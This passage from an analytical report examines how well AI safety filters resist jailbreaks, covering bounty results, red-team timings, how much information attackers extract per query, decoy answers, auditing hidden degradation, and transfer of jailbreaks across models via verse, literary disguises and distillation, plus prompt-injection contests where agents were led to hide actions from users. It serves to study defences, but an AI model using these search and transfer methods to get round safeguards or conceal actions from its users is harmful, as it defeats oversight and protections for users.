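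In February 2025, Anthropic opened a second challenge, with eight questions, to the public. Within six days, someone had passed all eight levels. By then, participants had sent about 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours, The Decoder reported. Passing every level did not require a single method that worked on all of them, and nobody had yet found such a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later confirmed that one participant had. The filter arguably lasted less than a week, but one universal jailbreak in about 300,000 messages is a far lower rate than any that Nasr and colleagues measured.

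Willison was disappointed that the original bounty rewarded only universal jailbreaks. He thought a method that worked on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. His view is reasonable if a single answer could do serious harm. In later tests Anthropic also counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. An answer was detailed enough if it met at least half as many grading criteria as the answer from a model without safeguards.

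*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports these counts for four versions of the system. In its results, a universal jailbreak is an attack that met this standard on all eight questions.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
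| Cheap filter followed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Current version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the three newer versions had less than half the vulnerability rate of the oldest. There is only weak evidence that the current version is better than the two before it. At the rate of the third version, testers would have found between one and two vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could easily be luck. At the rate of the oldest version, they would have found three or four.

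The zeros also need to be interpreted carefully, because Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the third version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The current version has had fewer attempts than the third, and may have faced less of this kind of attack. Still, the four universal jailbreaks for the oldest version took 27 hours each on average, and the only one for the second version took 100 hours.

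An attacker who gets through may also receive worse answers, because some jailbreaks make the model write in such a roundabout way that it reasons less well. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions, and its score fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. But developers can't count on this drop in accuracy. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

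### Why one test finds nothing and another succeeds

FAR.AI's ranking allows a comparison between developers because Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on every model. They tested 1,000 random combinations of their building blocks and another 500 that an experienced tester put together. Each combination first had to work on at least half of a small sample of harmful requests, then on half of a larger one. They tried those that passed on all 72 requests in one of five subjects, such as biological weapons or hacking, and counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on at least 75%.

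None of the 1,500 combinations was universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or for their predecessors Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. For xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the expert's were universal in at least one subject. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231. These counts may be too low, because the automated graders missed about 24% of the answers that human graders considered successful jailbreaks.

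Expertise made a large difference. A random combination had a 1.8% chance of being universal for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 46% for one of the expert's combinations. The expert knew little about each safeguard's hidden design and did not tailor the combinations to any particular model. The advantage came from experience of which techniques tend to work. An attacker without that experience who tried 100 random combinations on Gemini 3.1 Pro would still have an 84% chance of finding at least one that was universal.

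If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. More importantly, Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target's answers, so their ranking measures resistance to fixed attacks, in Nasr and colleagues' terms. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the strongest models, but found them too expensive to run on this scale.

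The UK AI Security Institute's testers, who adapt their attacks, developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, The Decoder reported, although FAR.AI's combinations had all failed on the same model. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

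Something similar seems to have happened with GPT-5.6. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article on a security vendor's website, OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and took measures against the reported attacks. If this account is right, it does not contradict FAR.AI's result. The institute's experts tested versions that OpenAI had not finished repairing, and they could revise an attack until it worked, whereas FAR.AI sent prepared messages to the released model through the interface customers use.

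The institute's working time is therefore a better guide to what a determined attacker faces. The time Davies reported rose roughly fortyfold, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours, between two models released six months apart. He credits investment in safeguards, such as separate filters, rather than the models' growing intelligence. In a competition his team ran with the company Gray Swan, models' scores on a science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. The working time also varied among different developers' newest models, from about 30 minutes for some to about five hours for others.

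GPT-5.5 took six hours to jailbreak, so the increase may not have continued at that pace, though this is only one model and one subject. The same number of hours may also represent a stronger defence than it used to, because Davies's team keeps improving its methods. He expects attackers elsewhere to do the same and thinks developers are still a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries. Seven hours of expert work will deter someone who is merely curious, but not a criminal group that expects to make money from the result.

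### How much the strongest filters keep secret

A filter's strength doesn't seem to depend on secrecy, since Anthropic's filters are among the strongest and it has published a great deal about them. Cunningham and colleagues name the model they built the main filter from, explain how they trained the part that reads internal activity, and give the formula that combines the two scores, weighted 55% and 45%. Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first generation, even includes the instructions for grading answers. Timm and colleagues believe that developers of weaker models could prevent the jailbreaks they found by adopting methods that others have already published.

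This shows that a filter can be very hard to break even when its developer has published the design, but not that publication made it stronger. Anthropic has worked on these filters for more than a year and paid many people to attack them, and that alone may explain the results. Nobody has tested two copies of the same commercial filter, one with a published design and one without. The closest test is the comparison with and without knowledge of MELON, where secrecy helped somewhat but the defence was weak in either case.

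Openness makes test results easier to interpret. If testers know nothing about a filter and fail to break it, the developer can't tell whether the filter is good or the testers were uninformed. The result may become worthless as soon as an employee leaks the design or an attacker works it out. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend that companies tell their human testers about every defence in the system. A filter that withstands informed testers should also withstand uninformed attackers.

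Anthropic has not published the trained filter or the training examples, and knowing the formula for combining two scores does not help an attacker who can't calculate either of them. The filter is probably the most valuable secret. With a copy, an attacker could test millions of phrasings on his own computer, use numerical optimisation, and send Anthropic only the ones he expected to work. Without one, he has to experiment on the live system, where Anthropic can watch him. He can still learn from the answers, and if they contain enough information, he may be able to build a rough copy of the filter himself.

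## How much can be learned from a system's answers alone

Supporters and critics of secrecy disagree first about feedback. A systematic search needs some sign that one attempt went better than another, so hiding a filter slows the search only to the extent that it removes those signs.

### Grades of feedback

An attacker learns most from access to a system's internals, which makes numerical optimisation possible. Numerical scores are less informative but still very useful. If a filter is 90% sure that a request is harmful, and 70% sure after a small change, an attacker who sees these scores knows that the change helped, even though the filter blocked both versions. If he sees only the verdict, he learns whether the filter blocked an attempt but not how close it came to passing. If the developer hides the verdict too, the attacker has to guess from the answer whether a filter intervened.

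*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) tested automated searches against seven models, varying what the searcher could see. A search needed about a thousand queries when the searcher could see only the text of the answers, about a hundred when the searcher could also see the numbers from which the model calculates each word's probability, and a few dozen when the searcher could read the model's reasoning.

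Mutual information, I, measures in bits how much one observation reveals about something unknown. According to one formula, an attacker who accepts a probability ε of failure needs at least log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε)/I queries. Doubling the information per query would therefore halve this minimum. The number of queries followed this proportion closely in searches that learned from earlier answers, but not in those that only kept rewording the request, because they made no use of the extra information.

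The formula can't be exactly right in every case. If the unknown is a single yes or no and the first answer reveals it with certainty, one query is enough, but for ε = 0.1% the formula gives ten. The measured proportion is better evidence than the proof, but it comes from attacks on models, not on the separate filters that protect the strongest commercial systems. Kaneko and Baldwin also counted a jailbreak as successful whenever a moderation program flagged the answer as harmful, even if the answer would have been useless to a criminal.

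### Bits per attempt

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten such questions are enough to find a number between 1 and 1,024 if each one rules out half of the remaining numbers. Someone who asks about one number at a time will nearly always hear "no" and learn very little each time.

A visible verdict is also a yes-or-no answer, so it carries at most one bit. If a fraction p of attempts pass the filter, the average is

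H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

bits per attempt. That is 1 bit if half of the attempts pass, 0.08 bits if 1% pass and 0.01 bits if 0.1% pass. A filter that blocks almost everything an attacker tries therefore gives him little to learn from, even if it announces every block.

If the developer hides the verdict, the attacker will sometimes guess it wrongly. Suppose the guess is wrong with probability e, whether or not the filter blocked the attempt. If a fraction p of attempts pass, each attempt gives the attacker H(p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e) − H(e) bits. The maximum is 1 − H(e) bits, when half of the attempts pass. The table shows how much hiding the verdict would lengthen a search if the length depended only on the information per attempt.

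| Share of wrong guesses | Most bits per attempt | Slowdown if half of attempts pass | Slowdown if 1% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (visible verdict) | 1 | none | none |
| 10% | 0.53 | 2 times | 3 times |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8 times | 17 times |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 times | 70 times |

Hiding the verdict slows a search more when successes are rare, because failures mistaken for successes then outnumber real ones. If 1% of attempts succeed and the attacker misjudges 10% of both successes and failures, about 108 of every 1,000 attempts look successful, but only nine are.

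All of these delays are finite. An attacker who guesses wrong 30% of the time could make each attempt 31 times, go with the majority, and be right about 99% of the time. If only 10% of the guesses were wrong, five attempts would give about the same accuracy.

These calculations assume that the mistakes are independent, that the filter stays the same and that the attacker uses the information perfectly. If the same phrasing always produces the same misleading answer, repeating it won't help him, and hiding works better than the table shows. Hiding works less well if his mistakes all go in one direction. Suppose half of the attempts pass, and he mistakes half of the blocked answers for real ones but never mistakes a real answer for a blocked one. He is wrong a quarter of the time and learns 0.31 bits per attempt. He would learn only 0.19 bits if the same number of mistakes were spread evenly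 between blocked and real answers.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated search had found universal jailbreaks for two leading deployed filters, Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The search used only the filters' decisions to block or allow, though it set off a great many flags. Because the filters' workings were hidden, this is strong evidence that a secret design cannot stop a search by itself. It doesn't show how well the search would have worked if the decisions had been hidden too. By the measure above, it would have needed more attempts, which would have given the developers more chances to notice it.

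### Guessing a hidden verdict

The benefit of hiding the verdict therefore depends on how often attackers guess it wrong. Tests of the programs that grade jailbreak attempts give a rough idea of how often that happens.

An open refusal is easy to recognise. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) describes a grading method that mistook 1.5% to 2.9% of refusals for successful jailbreaks. Even if attackers were wrong 3% of the time in both directions, each attempt could still give them about 0.8 bits of information. An open refusal is therefore practically a visible verdict, even if it doesn't mention a filter.

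Incomplete answers are harder to judge. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026), four AI models graded the same stored answers to requests for harmful code, and their reported success rates differed by a factor of two to four. They disagreed about programs that had a working structure but lacked the harmful part.

An attacker may do better than these graders if he can test the answer, for example by running a program to see whether it works. But a reader who asks the publisher's chatbot who the murderer is, and is told it's the gardener, can't tell whether that is true without reading the novel. Hiding the verdict helps the developer most when answers are hard to check.

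### How an auditor would detect silent degradation

Silent degradation is especially hard to recognise because models also give poor answers for ordinary reasons. Suppose a model completes 60% of programming tasks of a certain kind, and a hidden safeguard lowers this to 45%. If the safeguard acts on half of the tasks, each success or failure provides only about 0.016 bits of information about whether it acted, roughly a sixtieth of what a visible verdict can provide.

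An auditor would therefore compare many results. She would give the same kind of task to the suspect service and to a reference that she trusts, and measure the two success rates, p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>. If she accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, she needs about

n = 7.85 × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

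trials of each. The factor 7.85 comes from her choice of 5% and 80%. To detect a fall from 60% to 45%, she needs about 170 trials of each service. To detect a fall from 60% to 58%, she needs about 9,500.

The smaller degradation stays hidden much longer but protects much less. A competitor who can check the results will ask again after a failure. If the model normally succeeds 60% of the time, he needs 1.67 requests per success on average. The large degradation lowers the success rate to 45% and raises this to 2.22 requests, a third more. The small one lowers the rate to 58% and raises it to 1.72, about 3% more. Degradation does more damage to someone who can't recognise a bad answer, but such a person is also less likely to notice the degradation.

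A safeguard that acts on only some of the auditor's requests is harder to detect. If it acts on one in ten, the 15-point fall shrinks to an average of 1.5 points, and she needs about 17,000 trials of each service, a hundred times as many. The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic. If it had lowered success by 15 points on those requests, someone sampling all traffic at random would have needed nearly two billion trials to detect it. A company that builds frontier models would have needed far fewer, because the safeguard targeted that kind of work.

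An auditor can also learn more from each answer than whether it succeeded. Some researchers check whether a service runs the model it advertises or sometimes substitutes a cheaper one. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) needed only a few hundred requests, costing a few cents, to detect a substitute that was answering 10% of them. Their test also kept false alarms within the intended limit on all 26 honest services they checked. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) recommends counting the answers that show signs of a substitute, because averaging over all answers dilutes the evidence when the substitute wrote only a few. Sending many separate requests helps more than getting one long answer.

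These audits usually need a trustworthy copy of the model for comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), for example, assumes that the auditor can run the reference model on her own computer as often as she likes. Outsiders can't do this with Fable 5. They could compare it with a rival model, or test it on similar tasks that don't trigger the safeguard, but any difference might have a cause other than the safeguard.

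A dishonest provider can also try to deceive the auditor. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that recognise test questions and use the advertised model only for those, or that mix answers from two models at random. The rank-based test therefore uses questions that look like ordinary traffic.

An auditor who detects worse performance may still not know what caused it. Goldman reports that developers complained earlier in 2026 that quiet changes to Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code had made it perform worse. To a user, the effect could look much like that of a hidden safeguard, though the changes were not one.

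Finding the rule that triggers a safeguard takes even more work. Suppose the auditor compares the two services on 50 topics. At a 5% risk of a false alarm per topic, she should expect two or three false alarms even if there is no safeguard. If she lowers the risk to 0.1% per topic, she needs about 370 trials of each service on every topic to detect a 15-point fall, or 37,000 trials in total. She would then know the topic but not which requests within it trigger the safeguard. That may be enough for a competitor, who can use another model for that kind of work. A student whose project triggered the safeguard by mistake would need to know the rule to avoid triggering it again.

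### Secrets that escape by other routes

Users can sometimes learn from a developer's logs what they aren't told elsewhere. In February 2026, when a request to GPT-5.3-Codex looked like risky cybersecurity work, OpenAI sent it to the less capable GPT-5.2 instead. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, only an early version of one tool notified users of this at first, but the request logs showed which model had answered. In a forum post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a programmer describes how the service suddenly became slower and felt different one afternoon, so they turned on the logs and found GPT-5.2 named there.

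The logs were much better evidence than the change in speed, which could have had other causes. In another forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user estimated that the new model itself was about three times slower than its predecessor and wondered whether this was due to heavy demand after the launch. OpenAI had not tried to hide the rerouting and was already adding notices to its other tools. A developer that did want to hide such a verdict would have to remove its traces from the logs, response times and bills as well as from the answers.

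System prompts also often leak. A system prompt is the instructions a developer places before the user's conversation, for example to tell a chatbot which subjects to avoid. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and does not treat it as a security risk when someone gets Claude to reveal them. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a software security nonprofit, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Even if the exact wording never leaks, attackers can infer many of the prompt's restrictions by using the system and observing the results.

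OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose system prompt contains a transfer limit of $5,000 a day. A customer does no harm by learning the limit, but he might then persuade the chatbot to ignore it, so the bank should enforce it in a separate program that the chatbot can't overrule. The limit would then hold even if everyone knew about it. No such simple rule can decide whether a chemistry question is dangerous, so AI systems still need filters that use judgement.

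*Peering Behind the Shield* (2025) reports a way to identify which known filter a service uses from how the service responds. If that filter is openly available, an attacker can then download it and get complete access to its internals. A filter that a developer built for its own use and never released does not have this weakness.

*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports, based on tests with ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, that outsiders can also approximate an unpublished filter's behaviour. An imitation that agrees with the original on most requests may still be wrong about the unusual ones that get past the filter, so an attacker would have to check any results on the real system.

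A developer can try to remove such clues by having a second model reword every answer. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) tested this against a program that identifies which model is behind a service. The reworded answers stayed close to the originals in meaning and made the model harder to identify. However, the program was still right 24.4% of the time with the best rewording instructions, and up to 47.4% of the time with others.

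### Decoy answers

Some researchers want developers to give attackers false feedback. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing refusals with decoys, harmless answers that look like successful jailbreaks. When the main model refuses a request, a second model writes a decoy based on a short summary of the request, and a third judges whether the decoy is convincing. If it isn't, the second model writes another. An automated search that scores the decoy as a success will stop.

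Decoys make an attacker guess the verdict wrongly, nearly always in the same direction. In one test, an average of 91% of the decoys eventually convinced the judging model. If an attacker's own grading program were as easy to fool, and half of the attempts passed, each attempt would reveal only about 0.05 bits of information and the search would take about 20 times as long. A real attacker may be harder to fool, because the decoys were revised to convince the judging model.

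Zhao and colleagues tested decoys on six models with four automated attacks and four sets of harmful requests. Decoys lowered the average attack success rate by 11 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, which was already hard to attack, and by 61 points for a small Qwen model. The success rate fell below 5% in 48 of the 96 combinations of model, attack and request set, but in 18 of those it was already below 5% without decoys. Decoys helped less against an attack that develops over a conversation. On one set of requests, this attack still succeeded 74% to 80% of the time against three of the models.

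Decoys can also supplement other safeguards. When Zhao and colleagues added them to an output filter for GPT-4.1 mini, the conversational attack succeeded at most 2% of the time, but another attack still succeeded 30% to 41% of the time.

All four attacks ran with their original settings, so the results do not show what happens when an attacker knows about the decoys and adapts. Evidence from a related problem suggests that decoys might keep some of their value. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) tested whether fake weaknesses planted in software would distract AI models searching for real ones. A model warned that there might be decoys still confirmed 37.2% fewer real weaknesses than an equally warned model searching code without decoys. The warning also made the model find fewer weaknesses in code that had no decoys, presumably because it suspected that real ones were fake.

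In that experiment, the researchers could reveal that some weaknesses were decoys as long as they kept secret which ones. This resembles Kerckhoffs's distinction between a public method and a secret key, but the secret lasts only as long as the weaknesses are hard to check. A chatbot's decoy would probably fail quickly if it were a program the attacker could run, and last longer if it were a laboratory procedure that takes weeks to try.

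The harm to honest users is harder to judge from the published results. Zhao and colleagues found no loss of usefulness, but they measured it with IFEval, which tests how well a model follows ordinary instructions that give it little reason to refuse. Decoys would mainly harm people whose legitimate requests the model would refuse by mistake. For example, a nurse checking a prescription might ask what dose of a medicine is lethal. If the chatbot refuses, she can look the number up elsewhere, but if it gives her a convincing false number, she may rely on it.

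A precise filter would rarely make such mistakes, but a popular chatbot answers many questions. Anthropic's newer filters had a refusal rate of 0.05% in real traffic. If decoys replaced those refusals, 500 of every million harmless queries would get a deliberately false answer. The number would be much higher for Fable 5's stricter cybersecurity filters. Decoys would also confuse safety researchers, whose grading programs might count them as successful jailbreaks.

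A developer could reduce the harm by using decoys only when the filter is almost certain that a request is malicious, and openly refusing the other requests it flags. But each open refusal would show the attacker that his request had been flagged, giving him some of the feedback that decoys withhold.

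## Whether one discovered method defeats a whole family of systems

Hidden verdicts and decoys limit only what an attacker learns from the system he is attacking. If the publisher's chatbot resists every question about the murderer, a reader can practise on a rival's chatbot or a model he has downloaded, then try a phrasing that worked there. His chances of success depend on how many weaknesses the systems share, which researchers have disagreed about since 2023.

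### Four kinds of reach

Someone who says that a jailbreak "works on everything" may mean any of four things. The method may work for many forbidden requests on one system, as when a diary request reveals the ending of every novel in the publisher's catalogue. It may work on the publisher's audiobook assistant, which runs a different model behind the same filter. It may work on a rival publisher's chatbot, whose developer trained both the model and the filter independently. It may still work next year, after the publisher has moved to a newer version of its model.

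A string that jailbreaks one model for almost any request could still be useless on another model. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, studied strings of text that a program had optimised to make models comply with harmful requests. Most of the strings they found on poorly protected models also worked on new requests from five different subjects. But such strings worked inconsistently across the 13 openly available models they tested.

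Jailbreaks also vary in how many kinds of request they work on. Timm and colleagues counted how many of their five subjects each universal jailbreak covered. Jailbreaks made from random combinations of techniques mostly worked in only one subject, while combinations put together by an expert covered three or more much more often.

### Transfer and its base rate

A method transfers if it works on a system other than the one it was found on. A transfer rate means little by itself, because almost any method works on a badly protected system. It has to be compared with the base rate, which is the share of all methods that work on the second system.

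Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 techniques on two systems, A and B.

| | Works on B | Fails on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on A | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Fails on A | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 100 techniques that work on A, 30 also work on B, so the transfer rate from A to B is 30%. The base rate for B is 5%, so about five of the 100 would have worked on B if the two systems had nothing in common. A technique that works on A is therefore six times as likely as the average technique to work on B, a ratio known as the lift.

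In the other direction, 30 of the 50 techniques that work on B also work on A. That is a transfer rate of 60% against a base rate of 10%, which is again a lift of six. The lift is always the same in both directions, because it equals

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)),

where P(A) is the share of techniques that work on A. The transfer rate is higher from B to A simply because A is easier to break. Techniques from a well-protected system will therefore tend to transfer better than techniques from a weak one, even if there is nothing special about them.

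The lift can be misleading too. If half of all techniques worked on B, the lift could not exceed two, even if everything that worked on A also worked on B. The transfer rate matters more to an attacker because it determines how many attempts he has to make where B's developer can see them. Suppose the developer closes an account after ten failed attempts. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 40% with untested techniques and 97% with techniques that worked on A, if the attempts are independent.

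Jailbreaks can also be unreliable on the system where they first succeeded. If one works half the time on both system A and system B, a single test on B will fail half the time, even though the method works as well there as on A.

### Strings that transferred and strings that did not

The dispute began with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which used numerical optimisation on models with readable internals to search for one string that would make a model comply with any request. The strings reliably broke those models, and the paper also reported "a notable degree of transfer" to models that exposed only their outputs. This was a serious problem for secrecy, because hiding a model's internals might not protect it from numerical optimisation.

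In 2024 two groups found much less transfer. Meade and colleagues traced part of the difference to safety training. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers, a method called preference optimisation, were extremely hard to break even when the researchers optimised a string directly on them. Models trained only to imitate good answers looked safe because they refused ordinary harmful requests, but the strings broke them easily. The measured rate of transfer therefore depends on which kind of model the researchers target. The other group, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, looked for pictures that would jailbreak models able to read images, and reported their result in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*.

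Even closely related models may not share a weakness to such strings. *Snare* (2026) tested three downloadable models and versions of them adapted with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of additional parameters. Strings optimised on an original model often worked on that model, but their success rate fell to zero on the adapted version. Strings optimised on the adapted versions hardly ever worked on the originals. The paper proposes its own defence, so independent replication would make these results more convincing.

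An optimised string probably depends on a model's exact weights, so a small change to the model can make it useless. Jailbreaks that people write in ordinary language work through their meaning, which different models may process in much the same way. The failures of 2024 are therefore weaker evidence about these jailbreaks than about strings and images.

### Why models may share weaknesses

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether jailbreaks transfer between models that represent text in similar ways. They used 20 downloadable models from three families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 known techniques with 313 harmful requests to get 10,329 inputs, and collected ten answers to each input from every model, about two million in all. A grading model scored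 each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. They measured an input's strength on one model by averaging its ten scores, and counted it as successful on another model if at least one of its ten answers there scored 0.5 or more.

Angell and colleagues compared pairs of models using the internal numbers each model uses to represent 10,000 harmless prompts. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others that each model represented most similarly. The similarity of two models is the number of prompts on both models' lists divided by the number on at least one. If the two lists share 50 of their 100 entries for every prompt, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Values above 0.5 were rare.

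They then asked how well an input's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen input that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first than a randomly chosen one that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. Across all 380 ordered pairs of models, no very similar pair had a low value, but some dissimilar pairs had high values. Similarity therefore seems to be sufficient but not necessary for shared weaknesses. The relationship between similarity and this value was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The measure shows whether the same inputs tend to work on both models but not how many work, so it can't replace a transfer rate.

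Models may be similar because developers train them on much the same public text. Angell and colleagues mention a hypothesis that models trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a common representation of the world. If that is right, jailbreaks may transfer more often between developers' models as the models improve, but a study of 20 models at one point in time can't establish this.

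All the leading companies also use the same basic techniques for safety training, according to *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review. They typically show a model thousands of requests it should refuse, and it learns to recognise similar ones. If every company's examples are mostly plainly worded, a request written in an unusual style may get past all of their models.

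Distillation has the best experimental evidence. Angell and colleagues trained three models to imitate models from other families, using only answers to harmless instructions. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then worked better on the model it had imitated. An attacker could therefore make a better practice target while sending the real system only harmless requests. A filter for harmful content would not flag these requests, although the developer might notice one customer asking tens of thousands of questions.

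Many companies adapt the same downloadable model to their own purposes. *One Leak Away* (2025) examined versions of Llama 2 that had gone through further training. It used the original model's internal numbers to predict whether a jailbreak would work on a version not used to build the predictor, with an accuracy of about 75% or more. Attackers who know which model a company started from may therefore learn a lot about the weaknesses of its adapted version, even if the company keeps that version secret. This is compatible with the results in *Snare*, because a jailbreak's failure can be predictable too.

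The simplest reason one method can defeat a whole family of systems is that they share a filter. If one filter screens questions for several models, a question that gets past it on one model will get past it on all of them, though some of the models may still refuse to answer. Some filters, including Anthropic's newest, read a model's internal activity, so a developer has to train them for a particular model. A jailbreak that gets past such a filter on one model may not get past the filter trained for another.

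The UK AI Security Institute's search in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* defeated both Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters, but this does not show that a jailbreak found on one filter would have worked on the other.

### Harmful requests in unusual styles

The best-known claim that one method works across developers concerns poetry. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, had an AI model turn 1,200 harmful requests from a public test set into verse. They sent the original and verse versions once each to 25 models from nine developers, with no follow-up, no adjustment for any model and only ordinary access. The table gives the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

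| Developer | Plain requests | Requests in verse | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | 7.3 |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% | 3.2 |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | 7.4 |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% | 9.8 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% | 8.6 |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | 5.6 |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | 2.9 |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | 4.9 |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | 2.5 |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% | 5.3 |

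Verse made harmful answers more common for every developer, which suggests that their safety training has a common weakness. But "universal" overstates the method's reach, since it failed on more than 90% of requests to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. On one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, verse succeeded less often than plain wording. The researchers also wrote 20 poems by hand, which succeeded 62% of the time on average, ranging from none of the 20 on GPT-5 nano to all 20 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

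The results have some weaknesses. AI models graded the answers, and people checked only a sample. A version of DeepSeek's R1 turned the requests into verse, served as one of the three graders and was among the models tested. An answer could count as harmful because the model engaged willingly with the request, even if a criminal would have learned little from it. The published success rates don't show whether the same poems worked on different models, so readers can't calculate a transfer rate from them.

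*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the poetry study's researchers, tested 31 models, most of which were not in the poetry study, on harmful requests disguised in five other literary and scholarly styles. The Spokesman-Review mistakenly used that number when it reported how many AI systems poetry had tricked. Plain requests succeeded 3.8% of the time and disguised ones about 55%, ranging from 37% for the least effective style to 65% for the most effective. The disguised requests again succeeded least often against Anthropic's models, at 17%, compared with about 42% for OpenAI's and more than 65% for those of several other developers.

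Resistance to one style is evidently a weak predictor of resistance to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests in verse but to 25.5% of those in the five new styles. For OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 8.9% and 55.6%. The grading may explain some of the difference, since Galisai and colleagues told their graders to treat doubtful answers as unsafe. It can't explain most of the difference, because the same graders found few harmful answers to plain requests.

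Results also varied by subject. Claude Opus 4.6 gave harmful answers to 15.6% of all disguised requests, but to none of those about weapons capable of mass casualties. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave harmful answers to 61.4% of the weapons requests. Anthropic has built its strongest filters for this subject, and they may have blocked harmful answers that the model's own training didn't prevent. The study recorded only the final answers, so its results can't confirm this.

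### Prompt injection across models

Two large public competitions provide better evidence on transfer, because their organisers took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on others. The security company Gray Swan ran both with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second.

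| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |

A little over 3% of attempts succeeded in both competitions, but the tasks differed. In 2025, participants could address an AI agent directly or plant instructions in material that it read. In 2026, they could only plant instructions, and in most scenarios the agent also had to hide its actions from its user. The 2026 rules gave participants more information than most real attackers have, such as the conversation up to that point and the exact action they needed to cause.

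After the 2025 competition, the organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. One attack per scenario made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models broke their rules in nearly all scenarios. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to have the same weaknesses.

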